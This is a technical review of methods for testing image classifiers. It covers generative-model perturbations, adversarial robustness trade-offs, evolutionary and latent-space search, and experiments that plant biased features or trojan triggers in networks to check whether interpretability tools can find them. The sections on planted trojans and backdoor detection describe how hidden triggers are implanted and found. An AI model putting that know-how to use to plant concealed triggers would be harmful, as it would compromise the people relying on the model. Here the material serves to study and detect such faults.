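The researchers attribute the difference to the simplicity of digits. An ImageNet picture of the size they used has about 1,000 times as many values as an MNIST digit, and its coarse features can vary in many more ways. The adversarial training may also have been too weak to affect the result. Even if only one pixel changes, an L2 limit of 0.3 allows it to change by less than a third of the range from black to white, and an attack of that size lowered the model's accuracy only from 98% to 95%. Training with a larger limit would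 have better tested whether the trade-off occurs on simple images.

A third experiment used the Progressive GAN and a classifier that detects 40 attributes of faces. The researchers searched for perturbations that made the classifier predict ten chosen attributes at once, including baldness, blond hair and a hat. They inspected the faces themselves and judged that most had not acquired these attributes. The experiment shows that the method works with another generator, but it had no independent judges and no pixel-robust model for comparison.

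### Other possible causes of the gap

The pixel-robust models are less accurate on ordinary pictures, which might make them easier to fool in any way. The two ordinary models give a rough idea of how much accuracy matters. They differ by 9 percentage points in accuracy and by 8 in the perturbation needed in the first six layers. The pixel-robust models are 18 and 21 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but the perturbations needed to fool them are smaller by 56 and 60. Accuracy could explain this only if it mattered far more at the lower end of the range. The choice of seeds, if anything, favoured the pixel-robust models, because each model was tested only on pictures it had classified correctly before any change, and a weaker model tends to get the easier ones right.

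A model may also be easier to fool because its correct answers have only a small lead over the alternatives, but the paper does not report these leads. Low accuracy and small leads should make a model easier to fool at every depth, yet the same two models were much harder to fool in the last six layers. This reversal is better evidence for a real trade-off than the size of the gap in any one column.

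The table shows that the perturbation sizes are imprecise. A search over all 18 layers can leave 12 of them unchanged, so the smallest perturbation that works across all layers cannot be larger than the smallest that works in the middle six. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the search needed 35 or 36 across all layers and only 21 or 22 in the middle ones. Unless the slightly different sets of pictures explain the gap, the all-layer search must have overshot the minimum by at least about 60%. A likely reason is that Adam moves activations by similar amounts whether or not they have much influence on the classifier's answer, so part of the allowed perturbation goes to changes that have little effect.

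Overshooting matters only if it differs among the four models, which it may. The search follows gradients, which measure how the classifier's output responds to small changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite earlier work showing that adversarial training makes a model's gradients match visible features more closely. Such gradients may lead the search to coarse changes in fewer steps. The schedule would then exaggerate the difference, because the limit grows faster the longer the search runs. The limit passes 33 after about 72 steps and 97 after about 106, so a search that takes about 50% more steps ends with a perturbation about three times as large.

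Dunn and colleagues partly avoid this problem in experiments from their 2021 paper. They perturbed only the first six layers to make pictures that fooled an ordinary model, then tested the two pixel-robust models on them. The pixel-robust models correctly classified 27% and 24% of the pictures made to fool EfficientNet this way, compared with 56% and 53% of those made to fool it with small pixel changes. For pictures made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, they scored 25% and 22% when the first six layers were perturbed and 36% and 32% when the pixels were.

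Pixel-robust models are therefore vulnerable to coarse changes even when the search uses another model's gradients. These scores do not show that they are more vulnerable than ordinary models, because the paper does not report how ordinary models classify pictures made to fool pixel-robust ones. The paper also gives no scores for the unaltered seeds, and the pixel-robust models misclassify more than 40% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Judging by the votes in the 2020 experiment, about a fifth of the coarse tests probably no longer show the original class.

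Random targets make the test demanding because the search does not stop at other errors. As a picture changes from "volcano" to "goldfish", the classifier may give several other wrong answers along the way. The table therefore shows how hard it is to produce one particular error, which may be much harder than producing any error at all. The comparison is fair in that all four classifiers had the same combinations of seed and target, but a search for the nearest error might rank them differently.

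Distance in activations is also hard to interpret. A perturbation of 33 moves each activation by about a tenth of its standard deviation if it is spread evenly over 100,000 activations, but by a full standard deviation if it is concentrated in 1,000 of them, and the picture would then probably look very different. Because the scale is the same for every classifier, it can show which model fails at the smallest perturbation, but a perturbation three times as large may not look three times as large to a person.

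All the ImageNet results also depend on one generator. As Dunn and colleagues acknowledge, mode collapse can limit a GAN's variety, so a classifier may have weaknesses that BigGAN cannot reveal. The judges rejected more than a quarter of the seeds, which shows that BigGAN's pictures are often poor. The votes were also noisy. For the L-infinity model, the judges rejected 69 of 164 seeds in the tests of the first six layers but only 43 of 166 in the tests of the middle six, although the seeds came from the same list. The figure of 29 is therefore based on the 95 pictures left in the tests of the first six layers, the smallest sample in the experiment.

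### Evidence from backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested for a similar trade-off without a generator. They compared ordinary ResNets with 20 that were adversarially trained using both norms and five training limits for each. On the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained models' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, they did worse than expected from their lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

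Other experiments changed only the background. One compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten models trained against L2 perturbations lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than the ordinary models did, as did five of the ten trained against L-infinity perturbations. For an L2-trained ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 5, the relative loss was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

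In a second experiment, the models learned to tell land birds from water birds using pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten L2-trained models and six of the ten L-infinity-trained models lost more accuracy than ordinary models on birds with the wrong background.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the norms with a simple linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Some of these are core features, which determine the answer, and others are spurious features, which merely tend to accompany it. For normally distributed data, they prove that the loss under attack is

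c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ² is the ordinary squared error, θ is the list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants (about 0.80 and 0.36). The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, measured in the norm *q*, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and *p* is the attacker's norm.

For an L2 attack, *q* is also 2. A model that gives all its weight to one core feature has weights of 1 and 0, with a norm of 1. If it splits the weight equally between the core feature and a spurious one, the norm falls to 0.71, so the attack does less damage. Adversarial training therefore favors using the spurious feature, even though doing so makes ordinary predictions worse. For an L-infinity attack, *q* is 1, so the penalty is the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases. The spurious feature then helps only if its values are larger than those of the core feature, because the model can then give it a smaller weight.

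This gives a second reason for the trade-off, besides the loss of fine texture. Skies and lawns are coarse features, so greater reliance on backgrounds would also make a model more sensitive to changes in BigGAN's early layers. Those layers also control the object's shape and pose, which the evidence does not cover. The results of Dunn and colleagues do not show the difference between the two norms either, since their L-infinity model was slightly less robust than their L2 model to changes in the first six layers, but they had only one model for each norm.

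The trade-off does not always occur. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained it on ordinary data, perturbed the data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the correct answer, L-infinity perturbations often made the second classifier rely on it less. This could also happen when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature was easier to learn. Full adversarial training gave similar results. The experiments used artificial data, so they do not show how often these conditions hold for photographs.

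### Measuring the change in the finished picture

A related method starts from real photographs and measures the change in pixels instead of activations. In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, Čermák and Adam (2021) encode a photograph as a latent code *z*, split the decoder into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and add a perturbation *p* between them, so the new picture is D₂(D₁(z) + p). They search for the *p* that keeps this picture closest to the original while making the classifier misclassify it.

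The search runs in the opposite direction from that of Dunn and colleagues. To make a dog that EfficientNet-B0 labels as broccoli, it starts with a picture of broccoli and moves towards the dog. If a step would restore the correct answer, the program keeps halving the step until the result is still misclassified. Every intermediate picture is therefore misclassified, and the tester does not have to choose a limit in advance. Some traces of the broccoli remain at the end, such as a greener background or a different texture in the dog's fur.

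The choice of layer had the same kind of effect as in BigGAN. Perturbing the first intermediate layer turned a bird completely black and made its background uniform, while perturbing the third changed little more than scattered pixels. Čermák and Adam preferred the second, which produced changes such as a longer beak or lighter grass.

Measuring distance in the finished image makes the results easier to compare with norm-bounded tests, but it has the same weakness as pixel norms. A search that minimises L2 distance will avoid moving an object, even if the object would remain clear. On MNIST, the researchers also tried the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move to turn one image into another. It left fewer grey smudges around the digits but took too much memory and computation for ImageNet.

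Čermák and Adam also attacked a pixel-robust digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues. Their method fooled it but needed larger changes, under both distances, than it did for an ordinary classifier. Like the MNIST result of Dunn and colleagues, this shows no harm from adversarial training. Čermák and Adam's ImageNet evidence is weaker because they picked the animal photographs by hand, used broccoli as the only target and reported no independent check of the labels.

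### Newer models

No one appears to have extended the 2020 comparison to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or to newer pixel-robust models. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) is the closest later work. Its program, Detect, changes one of StyleGAN's 9,088 style settings at a time and records which changes greatly reduce a classifier's score for the correct class. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after the change and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

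Chen and colleagues compared how a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer recognise glasses, a task on which both were more than 99% accurate. Of the StyleGAN settings that strongly affected the ResNet-50, 65% were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for the transformer. The relevant settings were mostly in StyleGAN's early layers, which control shape, while the irrelevant ones were more common in later layers, which control texture and lighting. The transformer was more sensitive to overall lighting and face shape, and the ResNet-50 to details such as eyebrows and clothing.

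The difference may come from how much of each network was trained rather than from the type of network. Chen and colleagues trained all of the ResNet-50 on the face data but only the final layers of the transformer, which they suggest limited the transformer's ability to adapt to the task. Neither model had adversarial training, so the trade-off between coarse and fine robustness has not yet been tested on transformers with this kind of method.

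## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

When a test image fools an ordinary classifier, nobody knows for certain which feature of the image caused the error. A tester may suspect the clouds or the grass but has no known answer to check against. Researchers therefore plant a fault by training a known defect into a model, then see whether a test method finds it. They can also count the faults that the method misses, which is impossible with an ordinary model because nobody knows how many faults it has.

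Planting faults on purpose comes from mutation testing of conventional software, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small error, and testers count how many of the faulty copies their tests catch. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) describes the assumption behind this practice, called the coupling effect, that tests which catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Studies of conventional programs support this assumption, but the evidence for neural networks is much thinner.

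### Eight biased classifiers

Dunn and colleagues (2021) planted one fault in each of eight ImageNet classifiers. Every fault makes the classifier use an irrelevant feature to tell two similar classes apart. Such faults also arise by accident, for instance when most wolves in a training set stand on snow.

For each classifier, the researchers generated 200 tests with BigGAN, 100 starting from each class, by perturbing the activations of the generator's first six layers. A test took 0.8 minutes on average, so a full set took about two hours and 40 minutes. The researchers then compared each seed with the final image and counted the test as detecting the fault if the feature had visibly changed in the direction expected from that fault.

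| First class | Second class | Detected, first to second | Detected, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp, if colours are strong | Volcano, if colours are weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace, if the sky is clear | Castle, if the sky is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf, if on snow | Husky, if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Screen, if switched on | Monitor, if switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Orange, if there are leaves | Lemon, if there are no leaves | 69% | 11% |
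| German shepherd, if the tongue is in | Golden retriever, if the tongue is out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug, if the handle is on the right | Cup, if the handle is on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver, if it slopes down | Ballpoint pen, if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |

The palace and castle fault went from training data to test image in five steps:

1. The researchers collected pictures of palaces and castles and labelled each one by its sky, whatever the building: "palace" if it was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy.
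2. They trained the classifier on these pictures, then checked it on two small held-out sets. It was supposed to do well on the set with the same bias and badly on the set with the bias reversed.
3. BigGAN drew a palace that the classifier labelled correctly. Since the classifier goes by the sky, such a palace will usually have a clear one.
4. A program adjusted the generator's activations to reduce much the same loss as in the 2020 experiments, with "castle" as the target, but stopped only when "castle" led every other class by a fixed margin.
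5. The researchers compared the two pictures and counted the test if the sky had become noticeably cloudier.

The program makes whatever changes raise the output for "castle". In 67 of 100 palace images, these changes included visible clouds, even though nothing in the loss refers to the sky.

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rates. The classifier may have learned a different feature that happened to accompany the intended one. The check on held-out pictures would not reveal this if those pictures also contained the substitute. Or the generator may be bad at drawing the necessary change. The tests often removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added them to lemons, probably because BigGAN rarely draws lemons with leaves. The second reason fits this case better, since the same classifier produced both rates. Either reason could explain the results for the mug and the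 cup, where both rates are low.

### What the detection rates leave open

The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing which fault each classifier had. They acknowledge that this is subjective and published many of the images so that readers can check. They also argue that a method only needs to reveal a fault some of the time, which is reasonable if the tester knows what to look for. A tester who did not know and looked at ten of the pens that became screwdrivers would see the slope change in about one, probably along with several unrelated changes.

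The counts also lack a baseline. BigGAN changes many things at once, so some palaces might become cloudier as they turn into castles even if the classifier had no planted fault. Dunn and colleagues generated tests for an ordinary classifier with the same pairs of classes but did not report how often the eight features changed in them. Someone could still make this comparison, since the team released its program as *Software Artifact for Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

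The paper gives the detection rate of older methods as 0%, but the researchers argued for this figure rather than running those methods on the eight classifiers. The argument is sound for norm-bounded perturbations, because a change too small to see cannot visibly fill a sky with clouds. It is weaker for programs that make one fixed kind of change. A program that fades the colours could reveal the alp and volcano fault, and one that mirrors the picture would move a mug's handle to the other side and reverse the slope of a pen. The generator did worst on the mug and pen faults. But a tester would have to think of fading or mirroring the pictures first, whereas the generator doesn't need a list of suspected faults.

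### An unmodified classifier and the transfer test

Dunn and colleagues then tested an EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet models of the time, without planting a fault. They generated at least 200 failing tests for every pair of classes, but the images showed no pattern as simple as a cloudy sky. They concluded that the model relies mostly on features that people have no words for, such as the response of some filter to a patch of texture.

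Some of the new labels may also have been right. In their 2020 study, human voters upheld the original label for about 80% of images, but those votes were on random pairs such as a volcano and a goldfish. Even people find it hard to tell palaces from castles, mugs from cups, and screens from monitors, so a modest change may turn one into the other. The number of true failures among the EfficientNet tests is therefore unknown.

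Dunn and colleagues meant the transfer test to show that the generator finds different faults from pixel perturbation, not just different images of the same faults. On this view, two failures come from the same fault if one repair removes both. They used adversarial training as the repair and reasoned that, if the faults were the same, the resulting pixel-robust models would perform equally well on both kinds of test. But on the tests made for EfficientNet, both models scored 29 points higher on pixel tests than on generator tests.

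On the pixel tests, the two models scored within three points of their already low accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On the generator tests, they scored 27% and 24%, about 20 points below the roughly 46% and 44% expected if a fifth of those tests had the wrong label and the models otherwise performed as usual. Low accuracy and wrong labels therefore explain only part of the gap, assuming that the generated seeds were about as easy as ordinary photographs and that wrong labels were no more common than in 2020.

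A more serious problem is the lack of an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. Pixel perturbations made for EfficientNet may have little effect on any network of a different design, with or without adversarial training. With tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same design as the pixel-robust models, the gap between pixel tests and generator tests shrank from 29 points to about ten. This supports the suspicion, and Dunn and colleagues also attribute the change to the shared design.

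The generator's changes were also much larger, and all 1,000 that the researchers measured exceeded the usual L2 and L-infinity limits. A large change may confuse a weak model for reasons unrelated to any fault it shares with EfficientNet, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence that the two methods find separate faults.

### Hidden triggers and human guesses

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, had people who did not know the answers look for planted faults. The faults were trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The researchers planted 12 in one ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered examples. There were three types:

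- Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into an image. A clownfish patch, for example, makes the network answer "albatross". These worked on 92% to 98% of images.
- Style triggers redraw the whole image in a certain texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. They worked on 82% to 100%.
- Natural triggers are objects already in the photograph. The researchers relabelled some pictures containing a fork as "cicada", for instance. These worked on only 31% to 43%.

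They then tried nine tools that synthesise images to bring out a chosen class. For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. Two of the better tools used an image generator, one by perturbing its internal representation and the other by retraining it. None of the tools was generally successful with the style triggers. The image-and-text model CLIP, used as an automatic judge, was less accurate than the people.

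The researchers also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Most of them struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even when the image contained the trigger patch.

This eight-option test is stricter than a count by the people who planted the faults, because the judges are independent and the rate of lucky guesses is known. It is still easier than real debugging, where there are no options to choose from. A follow-up competition removed the options for four secret natural triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Another entrant found only the spoon.

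Both of the fully successful entries compared the trojaned network with a normal one. One listed the concepts that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary ImageNet model, and the other looked for differences in how the two models spread their predictions across classes. People looking for a fault that arose by itself usually have no clean version of the model. Two other entries, whose descriptions mention no such comparison, found three triggers each, which suggests that some triggers can be found without one.

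### Testers who do not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three spurious features in classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm each fault, they added the feature to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the class associated with the feature. They called a model defective if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every feature and class. A score like this could have helped Dunn and colleagues decide between their two explanations, because it tests whether the intended feature changes the answer by itself.

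In a study with 200 people, one group learned about the possible spurious features and the other did not. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those who did not know about the features, the defective model's median rating was 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they used any of three explanation tools. The only group to reject the defective model, with a median of 2, both knew about the features and used a tool that measures how strongly a named concept affects the output.

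Some tools also highlighted the tag in images when normal models ignored it, so a tester could easily have reported a fault that did not exist. Without normal models in the experiment, these false alarms would have counted as detections. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation tools, but people who inspect generated images also risk seeing what they expect.

### Faults of adjustable strength

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) found that tools for visualising a network could distinguish starkly abnormal models from normal ones but struggled with subtler anomalies. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how obvious the planted fault is.

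Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature was the direction of the X-ray, which differs between patients who are lying down and those who can stand. Over ten steps, they made the direction an increasingly good predictor of effusion in the training data. Then they used a generator to change only the direction in test images and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

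The share of changed diagnoses rose from 11% with no planted bias to 47% with the strongest. On real images, all ten classifiers had an area under the curve between 0.72 and 0.84 (a standard accuracy measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the bias.

The 11% is a useful baseline, though some of it may come from the generator altering signs of fluid when it changes the direction. In a separate comparison of generators, an independent classifier agreed with the original effusion label on only 73% of the images after this kind of generator had changed the direction, although some of the disagreements must be the classifier's own mistakes. The method measures reliance on a feature that the tester already suspects, which is easier than discovering one.

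Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, planted faults without training. They combined an existing object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. If the detector finds a bird but the second model finds no beach, the program lowers the score for "bird" by an adjustable amount. They built 130 such models with 18 types of fault. Because the rule is written into the program, researchers don't have to infer what a biased classifier has learned, although the second model can still misclassify the background.

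An agent based on a language model then looked for the faults. It proposed a feature, generated or edited pictures to test the idea, and revised its explanation if the new pictures did not receive the predicted scores. Its explanations were less accurate for weak faults and for unexpected ones, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations bias the search. A benchmark of only familiar stereotypes would hide this weakness, because an agent could do well by guessing them.

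Ten more models each depended on two attributes. Five of them required both at once, and the agent identified both attributes in four of these. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent identified both in only one, probably because it stopped looking after it found the first.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Ahmed and colleagues compared planted faults with 86 real bugs from deep-learning projects. For each bug, they planted new faults in the repaired model. They planted some before training, by altering the data or the training program, and others after training, by altering the finished network. They trained every version five times to allow for chance, and recorded which test inputs exposed which faults.

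Faults planted before training were more realistic. For most types of these, an input that exposed the planted fault was more likely than not to expose the real one. But the two sets of inputs typically had an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.25, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If a planted fault and a real one each caused 100 failures, an overlap of 0.2 would mean about 33 in common. The resemblance was weakest for bugs in the training data. Dunn et al. and Casper et al. planted their faults through the data, so this result is a reason for caution. It is only a rough guide, because most of the 86 bugs were programming mistakes rather than spurious features in photographs.

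Casper and colleagues also warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real bugs, because implanting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and response. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. It examined 33 models that had received extra training on one narrow subject, and found that the training left such clear traces in their activations that an automated agent could identify its purpose. The paper calls these traces artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. By that standard, a few hundred pictures of palaces and castles are a very narrow training set. Casper and colleagues came closer to following this advice, since each patch or style trojan altered only one in every 3,000 ImageNet pictures.

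*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without further assumptions, planted triggers can't be clearly distinguished from natural features. A network that labels any picture containing a fork as a cicada has learned a similar kind of association to one that links forks with food. To detect triggers, the paper therefore assumes that they are the strongest features in the training data. There is no reason to expect a method built on this assumption to work on the weaker associations that a model learns by accident.

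Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models, most of them for vision, and found 315 natural counterparts of planted triggers. In one ImageNet classifier, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign 94% of all validation images to a single wrong class. Existing scanners designed to find planted triggers detected at most 65 of the natural ones.

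Planted triggers therefore have natural equivalents, but a method's success at finding planted triggers was a poor predictor of its success at finding natural ones. The comparison somewhat favours Tao and colleagues, because their detectors produced the list of 315. A program also had to search for the triggers, and an ordinary photograph is far less likely to contain one than to contain a cloudy sky.

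## Searching generators for failures of ordinary models

Researchers began searching generators for pictures that an unmodified classifier gets wrong with *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). Its program finds a picture's latent code in a GAN, tries random codes in a slowly widening ring around it, and keeps the nearest one that changes the classifier's answer. In 2018, Song and colleagues made such images without a starting picture.

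Since then, researchers have replaced random guessing with evolutionary search, interpolation and gradients. An unmodified model has no list of known faults to check the results against, so people have to look at the images and decide whether the model or the image was wrong.

### Evolutionary search

Maryam and colleagues wrote one search program and ran it with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, so that any difference in the results would come from the generator. Later papers call the program GIFTbench. It keeps a population of 25 latent codes and gives each one a fitness score:

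fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), taken over every class *i* other than the expected one

Here σ is the classifier's softmax value for a class. A picture of a cat that scores 0.67 for cat and 0.24 for dog has a fitness of 0.43. If a change brings the values to 0.40 and 0.45, the fitness is −0.05, and the classifier now answers "dog". Lower scores are better for the search, and a negative one means success. Each round has five steps:

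1. The generator draws a picture from each of the 25 codes, and the classifier scores them. If any score is negative, the program returns the picture with the lowest score and stops.
2. Selection keeps the ten codes with the lowest scores.
3. Crossover makes 15 new codes. For each one, the program picks two of the ten at random, cuts both at the same random point, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other.
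4. Mutation adds random noise, multiplied by a step size, to every number in the new codes. The step size doubles if the best score has not changed since the last round, and otherwise returns to its starting value.
5. The program pulls any number that has left the generator's usual range back to the nearest limit.

The search runs for up to 250 rounds. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals the tester cannot see. Maryam and colleagues tried two starting step sizes, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of each generator's codes. Their classifiers ranged from a digit reader with 99.5% accuracy to an ImageNet model with 75%. On ImageNet they tested only teddy bears and pizzas, because they tuned the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, separately for each class.

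### From failures to true failures

The search almost always fools the classifier. With the larger step, it succeeded from every usable seed in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and generator, and from at least 97% of usable seeds in the other two.

To find out how many of these were true failures, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Two people saw each image and either chose the class it showed or said it showed nothing from the task's domain. An image counted as valid only if both gave it a class.

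The GAN's teddy bears show how much this can change a result. The classifier recognised 85 of the 100 seeds, and the search with the smaller step fooled it from all 85. The assessors accepted 63 of the resulting images as valid and judged that 23 of those still showed a teddy bear, so only 27% of the reported failures were true ones. For the diffusion model's pizzas, the figure was 86% with the larger step. The search produced 73 failures from 73 seeds, and the assessors judged that all 73 images were valid and 63 still showed a pizza.

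The next table gives the true failures among all failures for the larger step.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

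The diffusion model did best on photographs of objects and worst on digits, perhaps because it was trained on colour pictures and then had to be adapted to small grey ones. On CIFAR-10 it produced about seven times as many true failures as the GAN. The paper's text gives this as 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the two figures, 37 and 5, not their ratio. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are based on very few pictures, because the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

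Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make the images less valid or less likely to keep their labels. Most of their results support this, except those for the diffusion model's house numbers, where the smaller step gave 15 true failures out of 66 and the larger step gave 4 out of 95.

Images stop matching their labels because the fitness score improves whenever the classifier becomes less sure of "teddy bear", and making the image look less like a teddy bear reliably has that effect. Some of the images may also have been poor from the start, since nobody judged the seeds. The GAN was BigGAN, which had already produced many poor seeds for Dunn and colleagues in 2020.

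The diffusion model produces better images than BigGAN but takes far longer, about 1.9 seconds per image compared with 0.02. With the smaller step, a teddy bear search lasted 48 rounds on average for the diffusion model and 98 for the GAN. At 25 images a round, the diffusion model spends roughly 39 minutes generating images per seed and the GAN 51 seconds. Per true failure, the times are 88 minutes and three minutes. But someone has to look at 3.7 of the GAN's images to find one true failure, compared with 2.2 of the diffusion model's. If computing time is scarce, the GAN is still the better choice for teddy bears.

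### Mixing two pictures

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry, a program that changes an image toward a chosen class instead of mutating it at random. It uses a StyleGAN trained on the same data as the classifier. Suppose the StyleGAN generates a blue car, and the classifier's second most likely class is "truck". Mimicry then samples a code for a truck and mixes it with the car's code, using separate weights for different layers. The layers that receive more of the truck's code determine which of the truck's features appear in the car. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier is nearly undecided.

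Mimicry looks for boundary inputs, which the classifier scores almost equally for two classes. Aiming at the second most likely class should shorten the search, because the classifier is already closest to making that mistake. It also makes the result harder to interpret, since a picture halfway between a car and a truck may have no correct label. Such an input shows a failure only if people still clearly see a car.

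Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to keep Mimicry's pictures recognisable by pulling each code towards the average code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original code, w̄ is the average, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 the code doesn't change, and at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Moving the code toward the average, usually called truncation, makes the pictures more typical and less varied.

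For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer. Two annotators saw each image with its original class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class, so acceptance covers both validity and label preservation. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of the 25 images without truncation, 20 with ψ = 0.6 and 17 with ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the best setting raised the number accepted from 13 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, they accepted 23 without truncation, which left little to gain.

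Truncation probably helps mainly by improving the seed images. The program kept a mixed image only if its structural similarity to its seed was at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. So a failing image that looks nothing like the right digit must usually have come from a poor seed.

Another version lowers ψ separately for each seed, only as far as needed for the image to pass automatic checks. On MNIST it took 161 seeds to find 15 true failures, or about 11 seeds per failure, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10 it was hardly better than no truncation.

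Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation alone, lowering ψ until the classifier's prediction changed, without mixing in a second picture. They write in their abstract that mixing finds faults at a higher rate, but the results depend on the dataset. The best mixing setting found more true failures per seed on MNIST (9.3% against 3.8%) and CIFAR-10 (13.5% against 6.0%), while truncation alone found more on Fashion-MNIST (26.8% against 13.0%).

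### A fixed step towards another class

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) generates test images without a search. It uses a variant of the VAE that replaces each part of a code with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512 entries before decoding it. The seed is a real, labelled picture from the dataset. The program also encodes many pictures from other classes, called anchors, and divides the line from the seed's code to each anchor's code into ten equal steps. It moves three steps from the seed towards the anchor, decodes the result, and gives the picture to the classifier. Beyond five steps, the pictures begin to look like the anchor.

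The method is fast because every picture needs only one pass. It makes and tests 10,000 digits in about 9 seconds, while Mimicry takes about 38. For 10,000 ImageNet pictures, it takes 54 seconds and Mimicry takes 214. It also recorded more failures than Mimicry under the same budget, with 2,982 against 2,451 for one digit classifier and 6,137 against 5,614 for an ImageNet model. These counts are rough. For another digit classifier, the paper gives 2,875 failures in one place and more than 4,300 in another, apparently for the same setting.

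A failure here means only that the classifier's answer changed. No one checked whether the pictures still showed the original class, and Duan and colleagues call the changes signs of instability rather than definite errors. They measured closeness to the seed with DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. Their pictures stayed closer to the seeds than Mimicry's did, with an average distance of 0.066 against 0.114 on ImageNet. But pictures of different digits, perhaps a 5 and a 6, can also be close by this measure.

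The counts also lack a baseline. Encoding and decoding a photograph blurs it slightly even when the code is unchanged, and this blur alone may change some answers. The experiments start at one step, so they do not show how many failures come from the compression.

### One feature at a time

Evolution, mixing and anchors all change many features at once, so a tester who finds a failure still has to guess which feature caused it. Detect, the program Chen and colleagues used to compare a ResNet-50 and a transformer, avoids this by changing one StyleGAN setting at a time.

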